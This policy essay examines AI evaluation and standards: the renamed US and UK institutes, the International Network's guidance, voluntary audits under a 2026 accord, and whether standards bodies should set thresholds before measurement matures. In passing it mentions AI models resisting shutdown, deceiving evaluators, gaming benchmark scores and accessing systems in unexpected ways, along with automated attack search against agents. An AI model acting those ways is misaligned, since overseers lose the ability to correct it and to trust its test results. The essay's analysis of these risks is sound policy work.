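The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In January 2025 its stated job was to develop guidelines and safety mechanisms for advanced AI, as NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) shows. It was also taking comments on AI 800-1, a draft on managing the risk of deliberate misuse of powerful models. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026, NIST was writing the name as CAISSI.

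The centre's mission changed too. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists five priorities for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre still tests models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and leads a federal task force on these risks. The task force includes the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. In the slides, NIST does not mention any tests of whether a model accepts shutdown.

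The centre's work on agent security offers one possible alternative to a pass rate. CAISI built a system that searches for attacks by repeatedly altering and selecting them, and measures how much searching it takes to exploit a model. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how long they resist a timed attack with tools. Search effort is useful to regulators because they can compare it with an attacker's resources, but the figure depends on the search program, and a better program would make every model look weaker.

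The British institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025. One of its main contributions to measurement is Inspect, free software that sends questions to a model, handles errors and records the results. Inspect comes with many public benchmarks installed. Singapore has a similar package called Moonshot. NAAIMES recommends such software because evaluators who write their own code make more mistakes and their work is harder to check.

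In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network announced a new name, replacing "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

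### What the Network agreed on

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement, listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network agreed that evaluators should state their objective in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and match the test settings to their purpose. They should check results for faults, report each evaluation separately, estimate uncertainty, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

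The agreement covers good scientific conduct, which matters because many evaluators fall short of it. But it does not specify which benchmark, prompt or token budget to use.

The members had not yet agreed on whether every test needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured property could lead to harm. The list of open questions also includes what to test first with limited resources, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems rather than models.

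UK AISI summarizes answers that three members have since suggested. France's institute advises evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then begin with lightweight tests. This saves money, but such tests can miss dangerous capabilities that appear only with a large budget. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency, except for details such as weapons data and ways around safeguards. Singapore's institute recommends realistic environments and a mix of rule-based, automated and human grading.

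### What the July guidance leaves out

The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. The document covers automated capability tests and assumes that evaluators will use existing benchmarks. The next table compares its scope with clauses that a safety standard might contain.

| Possible clause | Kind of test needed | In the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores below a limit on a biology question set | Automated benchmark | Yes, except for how to interpret the score |
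| Safeguards withstand skilled attackers | Red-teaming | No |
| An agent cannot break into a defended network | Agent test | No, though many of the practices apply |
| The model accepts shutdown | Propensity test | No |
| The model gives novices no meaningful help with a weapon | Human uplift study | No |

The guidance also excludes open-world tests, which take place outside a fixed set of tasks, and assessments that need expert judges. It therefore leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe harm. For some of these, it refers readers to other work, including a RAND document on uplift studies and METR's protocol for agents.

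The choice was reasonable for a first document, since new evaluators will probably start with automated benchmarks. But the guidance warns that automation can push evaluators towards properties that are easy to score by machine. Standards bodies face the same pressure, because the internationally agreed methods they look for exist mainly for benchmark questions.

The omission of guidance on interpreting results matters just as much. Even where the Network has covered a test, someone else has to write the decision rule and decide how much uncertainty to accept. The gaps may narrow, since the Network's members plan to work on agents next and NIST expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

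### How much a voluntary institute can do

Companies don't have to follow anything that NIST or the Network publishes. This is a weak criticism of written methods, because standards are also voluntary until a law refers to them, and a legislature can refer to a good method whoever wrote it. It is a more serious criticism of testing. Unlike shopkeepers, who cannot refuse an inspection, companies choose whether to submit a model to AITE, so those that expect a poor result can stay away.

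The institutes can test models with public weights without asking the developer, but they need agreements to test closed models. By March 2026 CAISI had such agreements with three leading AI companies. The agreements gave it access to models before and after release and let it try to get around safeguards without breaking the companies' terms of service. That is better access than most outsiders get, but the agreements provide for sharing results confidentially, which limits what the public learns. A company unhappy with its treatment could also decide not to cooperate next time.

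Limited capacity slows NIST's work. NIST schedules AITE's phases according to its capacity and the number of outside participants, and tests models in the order they arrive. In March 2026 it asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. A metrology institute normally builds up references over decades, but an AI test can become too easy within a year or two, so a small programme may never catch up.

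The effect of political direction on NIST is harder to assess. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It also called for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A measurement body loses credibility if politicians decide which findings are welcome, and a test of bias shows little unless it is run on models from every country.

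But the technical work continued after the name change, including CAISI's study of cheating, the statistics in AI 800-3 and the draft on benchmarks. None of these depends on the administration's view of China. CAISI can also use its system for attacking agents to compare American and Chinese models by the same method. The stronger criticism is that an institute that prioritizes adoption and national security has less reason to spend scarce staff time measuring deception or resistance to shutdown.

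Secrecy is a separate problem. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There are good reasons to hide test questions that could help an attacker, but there is less reason to hide what the tests measure, and outside metrologists cannot check a method without seeing it.

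### A clearinghouse for evaluators

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a new federal body to oversee AI auditing firms. It would accredit the firms against minimum standards, fund them through fees that companies opt into, and assign them to audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys and medicines, whose manufacturers cannot certify the safety of their own products. They say AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies choose. This is overstated, since CAISI and the British institute also test models, though both usually need the company's cooperation.

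Assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose them, would remove one source of error. In the Network's pilot, each institute wrote its own prompts for a reading test, and the standard deviation between institutes was 4.7 points. If commercial laboratories differed that much, a company that tried three and reported the best result would score on average about 4 points higher (0.85 × 4.7) than if it had been assigned one.

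The clearinghouse could also produce the data on reproducibility that the field lacks, although this is not among its four main recommendations. It could occasionally give the same job to two auditors without telling either. If d is the difference between their scores and n is the number of such pairs, the reproducibility standard deviation is

s_R = √(Σd² / 2n)

With 50 independent pairs and normally distributed differences, the 95% interval for the true value would run from about 0.84 to 1.24 times the estimate. For an estimate of 4.7 points, the interval would be 3.9 to 5.8, compared with the interval of 2.5 to 30 from the pilot's three institutes. Companies release too few leading models to supply 50 pairs quickly, so the clearinghouse would probably have to include older or open models.

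Accrediting AI auditors would be harder. An accreditor of weighing laboratories can check their calibrated weights and their results from comparisons with other laboratories. An accreditor of AI auditors could check staff qualifications, conflicts of interest, record-keeping and perhaps performance on a frozen model, but not yet whether an auditor's uplift or propensity tests give the right answer, because nobody has a reference answer. Accreditation might therefore make weak measurements look stronger than they are.

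Opt-in fees bring back part of the problem of voluntary testing, since the least cautious companies could decline to join. The alternative under discussion in Washington would leave even more to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a plan under which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. The body would have better access to models and engineers than NIST does, but the companies would write the tests their own products have to pass.

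## Standardizing too early and standardizing too late

Perhaps standards bodies should wait for better measurements, since official standards can make weak ones look stronger. NIST warned in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that a standard that gets ahead of the underlying science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of leading American companies, agreed in its comments on the draft plan, but mainly because it wanted to preserve the capacity for innovation. Its members include the chief executives of some of the largest AI developers, which have an interest in delay, although it also called the timely creation of standards essential in the same comments.

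### The case for waiting

Neither body spelled out the whole argument. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. A standard that requires a certain result needs a valid measure of the property it names.
2. For many safety properties, nobody has such a measure.
3. A standard built on a weak measure is hard to replace later.
4. It makes systems that pass look safer than they are.
5. It leads companies to work on the score instead of on safety.
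6. Together, these harms are worse than having no standard while research continues.
7. Standards bodies should therefore wait until valid measures exist.

Only performance standards need a valid measure. A committee can define terms, require records or describe a test procedure without knowing what score is safe. NIST calls process frameworks especially important while the metrics for performance standards are missing.

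Few people dispute that measurement is immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says so in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices for safety evaluations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current approaches as generally lacking standardization, repeatability and precision. But some topics are further along than others, as NIST's own ranking shows:

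| NIST's assessment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standards | Terminology, risk management, ways to demonstrate construct validity, tests for bias |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Conformity assessment, test datasets, energy consumption |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Techniques for explaining a system's decisions |

NIST thought that even in the first row, some subtopics might need more study, including red-teaming and the best way to test for safety risks. It therefore never argued for waiting on every topic. The ranking is also getting old, since the April 2025 reissue of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only minor editorial changes.

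### Would a bad test be hard to replace?

The usual example of lock-in is the keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew QWERTY. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

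Brian Arthur described the mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, adopters arrive in random order and benefit from making the same choice as earlier ones. Suppose half of all laboratories prefer safety test A and half prefer test B. A laboratory that prefers A will still choose B if

r(n_B − n_A) > a − b

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier users, r is the value each earlier user adds to a test (because scores are comparable and software is shared), and a − b is the strength of the laboratory's preference for A. If a − b is 10 and r is 1, every later laboratory chooses B once B is 11 users ahead. Which test gets that far ahead depends on the order in which laboratories happen to choose, not on which test measures safety better.

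Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The Navy experiments were poorly controlled, and August Dvorak, who had patented the rival layout, was apparently involved in running them. A more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better standard offers large gains, somebody can profit by organizing the switch.

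This makes the keyboard weak evidence for lock-in, but switching to a better standard is a less promising remedy for safety tests. An office that switches to a faster keyboard keeps the savings, whereas a company that passes an easy safety test has little to gain from a harder one. Most of the people a better test would protect have never heard of either test.

AI benchmarks have been easy to abandon so far. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and no law had required anyone to use it. A test is more likely to become locked in once a law cites it, certificates depend on it and a committee has to agree on any change.

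Waiting does not prevent lock-in either, since QWERTY won without a standards committee imposing it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that if formal bodies cannot work faster, companies will keep setting standards in practice through their platforms. Its example is the internet's TCP/IP protocols, which developed through a fast, open process and outpaced the more formal OSI standards. Safety tests are under less pressure to converge than software that has to connect, but if standards bodies wait ten years, regulators and buyers may already rely on the tests the biggest companies preferred.

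### False assurance and work on the score

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group. The group warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

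Without a standard, though, the public still gets assurances from the companies. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations already stand in for standards. Companies describe their own tests in the language of standards, which suggests a consensus among independent experts that doesn't exist. A weak official standard does more damage than a company's claim only to the extent that people trust it more or the law gives it more weight. The committee can limit that damage by certifying only what the test measured.

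Companies chase benchmark scores even without a standard, but a legal pass mark changes their incentives. It gives them more reason to game the test, because failing has more serious consequences. However, it rewards only the points needed to pass, whereas a leaderboard rewards every extra point. A company just below the pass mark has a strong regulatory reason to train for the test, while one well above it has no such reason to continue. Scores are therefore likely to be most distorted for systems near the pass mark, where a wrong verdict is also most likely.

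### What the thermometer shows

Yu and colleagues contrast AI safety scores with temperatures, which are comparable because their scales are anchored to physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Scientists used such points long before they understood them, which suggests that standardization can begin before measurement is mature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a circular problem they faced. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist has to know the temperature, which requires a thermometer that is already reliable.

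Instrument makers marked their scales at the boiling point of water, among other points, without waiting for a solution. Investigators then discovered that the temperature at which water boils varies with the air pressure and even with the vessel. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish published a procedure for fixing the boiling point with the thermometer held in the steam instead of the water. Steam gave steadier readings, although nobody could yet fully explain why.

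In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat, and physicists used that theory to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists adopt an imperfect standard, use it to learn more about the subject, and then correct the standard using what they learned.

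AI evaluators can use Regnault's method. The three institutes in the International Network's pilot found faults in their procedures without knowing the model's "true" ability, but only because they had agreed on a benchmark first.

The comparison has limits because AI systems, unlike water, can adapt to a test or learn its answers. Temperature also turned out to be one well-behaved quantity, whereas "bias" or "alignment" may be several, and the process took more than a century. Most importantly, Cavendish's committee wrote a test-method standard and did not decide which products people could sell, so its mistakes were easy to correct. The history is good support for agreeing on test procedures before the science is finished, but hardly any for setting pass marks that early.

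### The case against waiting

The opposite argument also deserves a full statement:

1. Companies release new models whether or not a standard exists.
2. Without a common test, each company chooses its own, and nobody can compare the results.
3. Methods improve when many laboratories use the same test and share the data, so waiting delays the very measures that people are waiting for.
4. Laws, contracts and insurers demand checks anyway, so auditors will have to use some criterion.
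5. An imperfect common standard is therefore better than none.

The lack of comparability is well documented. In a second *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluations of the most advanced models differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the differences are not always visible. Two laboratories may both report that a model gives an attacker little help, even though one assumed the attacker was a trained chemist and the other assumed a beginner. A reader who sees only the conclusions would think they confirm each other.

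*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues for drafting early guidelines in interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. The guidelines will be imperfect, but drafting them reveals where researchers disagree, and a field that grows without any may become too varied to organize later. This argument assumes that researchers will keep revising the guidelines. If everyone uses the first version just to avoid criticism, the field will collect plenty of shared data that isn't very informative.

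*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that insurers can use standards to price cover for AI agents only if the standards are detailed, up to date and auditable. It also reports urgent industry demand for standards bodies to move faster. Weidinger and colleagues observe that other fields built their evaluation systems in response to crises, which is a reason not to treat waiting as the cautious option.

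Comparable results and shared data require the same procedure and the same reporting, which a test-method standard provides. The argument does not show that the common standard should also contain a pass mark. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the arguments for waiting mostly concern performance standards and the arguments against it mostly concern methods. The exception is the demand from laws and contracts, which does require a pass mark because an auditor eventually has to give a yes-or-no answer.

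### The audit deadlines

In September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Illinois has passed a separate law that will bind large developers.

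| Deadline | What companies have to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | No |
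| From 2028 | Undergo annual independent audits in Illinois | Yes |

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI regulation bill on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Audits under the law will cover developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the start date as 2028.

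The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The "minimum internal standards" also appear to be the companies' own, so an auditor might check a company against rules that the company wrote a few weeks earlier. According to a White House statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from Reuters, one purpose of the controls is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". There is no agreed test for what counts as unexpected, so somebody will have to decide.

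### What auditors can check today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors can begin verifying claims now, because the company's claim supplies the criterion. To evaluate systems, they also need standards for the properties of models, and these mostly do not exist yet.

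An auditor checking the control on unexpected access, for example, can sample the logs, plant a few known violations to see whether staff notice them, and rerun a published test. These checks don't show how often the model would break into a system in an untested situation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says more generally that it is still "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

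Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly comment on particular systems. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level.

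Several of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but to their credit they say plainly what audits can't do. An audit commissioned to meet the December deadline will probably reach only the first level, or perhaps the second. A company could still advertise it as proof that an independent auditor had found its models safe.

The audits may also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance after a change to the model or its software. An annual audit of a company's decision-making might stay useful for most of the year, but the results of an annual test of its models might no longer apply after the next release.

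It is also unclear how good the auditors will be, and Avani Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from strict entry rules, but the accord does let companies seek out a lenient auditor.

### Comparing the two errors

A simple calculation shows when it is worth adopting a doubtful test. Let v be the probability that the test works, B the net benefit of having a working test now instead of later, and C the cost of adopting one that does not work. Adopting it now is better if

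vB > (1 − v)C, or v > C / (B + C)

In the following three uses of a test, the figures are invented and the alternative is to wait three years for a working test.

The first is a limit on how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests. A working test saves users $10 million over three years, and a bad one wastes $5 million.

The other two uses concern weapons. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1% chance of happening over three years, an expected loss of $10 billion. A working test reduces that chance by a quarter, which is worth $2.5 billion. If companies run the test in addition to their existing safeguards, a bad test wastes only the $100 million spent on it. But if passing lets them drop other safeguards, a bad test might double the chance of disaster, adding $10 billion to the expected loss.

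The last column of the table shows the case where a bad test stays in force for six years instead of three. This doubles the test's cost and keeps the working test out of use for three years.

| Use of the test | Confidence needed if a bad test lasts three years | Confidence needed if it lasts six years |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on needless refusals | 33% | 67% |
| Weapons test added to other safeguards | 4% | 52% |
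| Weapons test that replaces other safeguards | 80% | 90% |

Whether to standardize a test now or wait depends more on what passing it allows a company to do than on the stakes, which alone favour neither choice. Even a very doubtful test may be worth having if a bad result adds safeguards and a good result removes none. But the committee needs to be quite sure of the test if a good result removes safeguards, and the evidence on elicitation and evaluation awareness gives little reason for that confidence.

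Lock-in makes the biggest difference to the additional weapons test, because a bad test does harm mainly by delaying a good one. If research would not have produced a better test in those six years, the required confidence falls back to about 4%. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely research is to produce a better test in that time.

The calculation can also include Business Roundtable's concern about innovation. If the bad additional test kept a useful model off the market for three years, at a cost of $2.5 billion, the confidence needed would rise from 4% to 51% even without lock-in. Nobody knows the real figures, least of all the chance of a disaster, and tests usually work only partly. The calculation is mainly useful for finding which assumption people disagree about.

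### Provisional standards and expiry dates

ISO can already publish documents before a full standard is ready. It issues technical specifications, such as TS 4213 on classifiers, for subjects that are still developing. It also issues "publicly available specifications", which it must convert into full standards or withdraw within six years.

The label does not stop a regulator from relying on such a document. China's pass marks first appeared in a technical document that was not legally binding, yet companies had to use it when they filed their services. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), on quantum technology, suggests tying how binding a standard is to how mature the technology is. A law applying this rule to AI could let regulators cite a provisional test as a reason to investigate a system, but not as sufficient grounds to approve it.

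The same work recommends sunset and review clauses so that a temporary standard does not become locked in without anyone examining it. In the table above, an expiry date keeps a test in the three-year column. The date works only if renewal requires an active decision based on new evidence, because a committee short of time will otherwise renew the text unchanged.

The law also has to specify what happens if the test expires and there is no replacement. The limit on needless refusals could lapse. If a weapons test expires, the stricter safeguards could apply to everyone until a new test is ready. That would give companies a reason to help develop the new test, though they would also lobby hard for an easy one.

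A fixed date may be too late. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, and a standard could do the same. For example, it could lapse if the test questions leak, if another laboratory tries and fails to reproduce the results, or if several models score nearly full marks.

Scheduled revision is gentler but usually slow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recounts that the TOP Guidelines, a set of openness rules for scientific journals, appeared in 2015 and received a substantial update in 2025. A decade of use across thousands of journals improved them, but an AI test that waited ten years for its first major revision would be useless for most of that time.

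### Reporting before thresholds

The guidelines for randomized trials also suggest an order for making rules binding. As the field matures, institutions could turn selected guidelines into formal requirements, such as registering a trial in advance or reporting a minimum set of details. Neither requirement depends on an agreed limit for the result. Advance registration would also address selective reporting, which was a problem in medicine and economics when researchers did not commit to a plan beforehand.

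If every developer had to run one common procedure for two years and publish the score, the settings and the uncertainty, a committee could choose a threshold using data it can't get today. It could see how far laboratories disagree, how scores change between model generations and which systems a proposed limit would have stopped.

But a company that only had to report its results could publish an alarming one and release the model the next day. For a catastrophic risk, a score that crosses a provisional threshold should also trigger requirements such as extra safeguards and an outside review. The threshold would need a wide safety margin at first. According to the Singapore Consensus, better metrology should reduce the need for large safety margins, so the committee could narrow the margin as measurements improve. Companies that found the early threshold too strict would then have a reason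 to pay for better measurement.

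## How to tell when a measurement is ready for a standard

A committee that wants to move from reporting rules to thresholds needs a way to tell when a test is good enough. Toxicologists, examiners and materials engineers have long had to make the same decision, and their rules suggest six criteria:

- a defined construct
- evidence of validity
- known uncertainty
- reproducibility across independent laboratories
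- resistance to gaming
- a justified link from score to harm.

### Where the criteria come from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes guidelines that governments and companies use to test chemicals. In its 2005 guidance on validating such tests, the OECD asks that a test be reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. A test is reliable if its results agree within and between laboratories over time, and relevant if it correctly measures or predicts the effect that matters.

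The OECD's principles, which date from a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, begin with what a test is meant to measure. Whoever proposes a test has to state why regulators need it, how its result relates to the toxic effect, and what its limitations are. For AI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, list what the definition excludes, and measure each component separately. But Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks explicitly described their blind spots.

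The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three American professional associations, lists how people arrive at their answers as one source of evidence for a test's validity. This evidence matters for AI too, because a model that has memorized a leaked answer gets the same score as one that works it out.

Toxicologists also try a new test on chemicals whose effects they already know, preferably with coded labels so that the laboratory can't tell which is which. An AI committee could do the same by planting flaws in half of a set of models, but it would need many models. A test that classified 20 out of 20 correctly could still be wrong up to 14% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

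The American standards organization ASTM (2021) has the most detailed rules for uncertainty and reproducibility. Every ASTM test method must state how much results vary within one laboratory and between laboratories. The study that measures this variation has the same basic design as in ISO 5725, but ASTM recommends two steps beforehand. Engineers vary conditions such as temperature to learn which ones the written method has to control, then try the method in at least two laboratories. The full study needs usable results from at least six laboratories, so organizers should start with eight or more. It should include at least three materials with different levels of the measured property, and no more than half of the laboratories should belong to one organization.

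A cyber test could follow the same plan, with prompts and token budgets in place of temperature, and weak, average and strong models in place of materials. The ASTM practice covers only tests that produce a single number, but a success rate qualifies because ASTM lets evaluators score each outcome as 0 or 1 and average the scores. Under these rules, the International Network's joint exercises were pilot runs, since they involved three institutes at most.

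Laboratories can also agree with each other and all be wrong in the same direction, an error metrologists call bias. According to ASTM's *Interlaboratory Studies Program*, nobody can establish a test's bias without an accepted reference value, but the written method should state the direction or limits of the bias if these can be estimated. A dangerous-capability test method could state the direction, because weak elicitation makes scores too low, though nobody knows by how much.

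AI models can learn a test's answers and chemicals can't, so toxicology is a less useful guide to preventing gaming. A committee could keep test questions secret, as exam boards do. It could also ask an independent team to try to raise the score without changing the property being measured, and publish how much the team raised it. *Benchmark Readiness Level*, an online proposal for rating AI tests from 1 to 9, calls for attacks on a test's validity from level 6 and attempts to catch models manipulating their scores from level 7.

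The last criterion, the link to harm, requires looking beyond the test itself. Before regulators accept a validated chemical test, the OECD also wants it to protect people or the environment at least as well as existing methods do. Drug regulators keep checking for harm after approval. Weidinger and colleagues describe reports to an American database that revealed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a different dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Incident reports could reveal everyday AI harms in the same way, but a threshold for weapons has to work before any incident occurs.

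In that case the link has to rest largely on argument. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Three of these are that the developer considered all the relevant threats, that the test task is a valid proxy, and that elicitation was adequate. The case for safety can fail if any of them is wrong. If an expert gives each of the three an 80% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%.

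### What each kind of evidence allows

A committee can write some kinds of standard before a measurement meets all six criteria. The table shows the strictest kind that each level of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Kind of standard | Example for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed definition | Vocabulary | What counts as a successful attack |
| A documented procedure | Reporting rules | Companies publish the score with the agent software, token budget and number of attempts |
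| Known uncertainty and reproducibility between laboratories | Test method | All laboratories run the same tasks in the same way |
| All of the above, plus validity, resistance to gaming and a justified link to harm | Threshold | A company must add safeguards if the model succeeds more than 10% of the time |

The table omits process standards because they don't depend on measuring the model. A test method doesn't need proof of validity if the committee calls the result "success rate on these 40 puzzles" rather than "cyber capability".

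Other fields also match the evidence they require to how a measurement will be used. *Recommendation on Test Readiness Criteria for New Approach Methods in Toxicology* (Bal-Price, Hogberg and colleagues, 2018) describes readiness levels for tests of whether chemicals harm the developing brain. The level a test needs depends on how people will use the data, which may be only to decide which chemicals to test further. In its March 2026 draft guidance on drug tests without animals, the US Food and Drug Administration also considers the context of use, according to PharmTech (2026).

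*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) applies the idea to AI by calling for deeper evaluation of tools that have a bigger role and could do more harm. Of 60 randomly chosen papers, 68% were at the exploratory stage, 32% were at the validation stage, and none were at the deployment stage.

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) divides the development of AI evaluation as a field into three stages. In a nascent field, researchers explore and define basic terms. In a maturing one, they informally agree on good practice. A mature field is "ready for law", with widely accepted methods and defined consequences for each result. Researchers can then also give statistical guarantees, for example that a bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses. Apollo compares this stage to aviation after about 1960. A commenter on a repost of the article objects that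 a few variables such as temperature, pressure and speed describe most of an aircraft's surroundings, while language models work in conditions that vary in far more ways.

A test can be strong on one criterion and weak on another, but Apollo's stages and the nine readiness levels each rate a field or a property on a single scale. A refusal benchmark, for example, may be easy to reproduce but have no known relation to harm. A committee that saw only its average rating could set a threshold it cannot justify. UK AISI similarly distinguishes between uses of independent evaluations. It considers the science too new for them to certify a system as safe, but values them as a check on companies' claims.

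### How face recognition tests matured

NIST's tests of face recognition show how long it can take to meet these criteria even when the property is easy to define. The tests grew out of FERET, a US government programme that began in September 1993. According to NIST, the programme paid for research, collected photographs and ran evaluations. The organizers eventually had 14,126 images of 1,199 people, which they divided into one part for developers to work with and another that the evaluators kept secret for the tests.

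After the Patriot Act told NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, NIST and other agencies ran a much larger test in 2002. Ten companies took part, and the data included 121,589 images of 37,437 people. The evaluators compared indoor with outdoor photographs and examined results by sex and age. Further rounds followed, and in 2006 NIST again used data that developers had not seen.

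The evaluators could also define exactly what they were counting. A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a limit t. Two error rates describe the result:

false match rate = share of pairs showing different people that score at least t  
false non-match rate = share of pairs showing the same person that score below t

Raising the match threshold t reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so evaluators fix one rate and compare programs on the other. Phillips, Grother and Micheals report that error rates for photographs taken in studio-like conditions fell about a thousandfold over twenty years. By the 2006 and 2010 rounds, the best programs rejected fewer than 1% of pairs showing the same person while accepting 1 in 1,000 pairs showing different people.

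A framework for biometric evaluations was developed alongside the 2002 face recognition test, and NIST soon used it on a fingerprint matcher too (Cover Pages, 2003). The framework's developers complained that poor documentation often made biometric evaluations impossible to repeat.

In 2006, 13 years after FERET began, ISO and IEC published the first part of ISO/IEC 19795, a standard for testing biometric systems and reporting their performance. It covers error rates, test methods and reports, but buyers and regulators decide what error rate is acceptable. One false match in 1,000 comparisons might be tolerable at a passport gate that compares each traveller with one photograph. At that rate, if the police compared the same traveller with a list of 10,000 suspects, they would get about ten false matches.

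AI safety tests lack several of the conditions that made this possible:

- A pair of photographs, like a pair of fingerprints, has a right answer, but nobody has an answer key for whether a model is aligned.
- Comparing photographs is also what the programs do in use, while answering biology questions is only a proxy for helping someone in a laboratory.
- Companies wanted their programs to score as high as possible, so the evaluators did not have to worry that a low score hid a better program. In a dangerous-capability test, a low score suits the company.
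- The task stayed the same while the programs improved, so evaluators could compare results over two decades, far longer than most AI tests stay useful.

Cyber capability comes closest to meeting these conditions because a program can often check whether an attack worked. Keeping test data secret would help with measuring every property, but it would not give evaluators an answer key where they lack one.

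### Five properties compared

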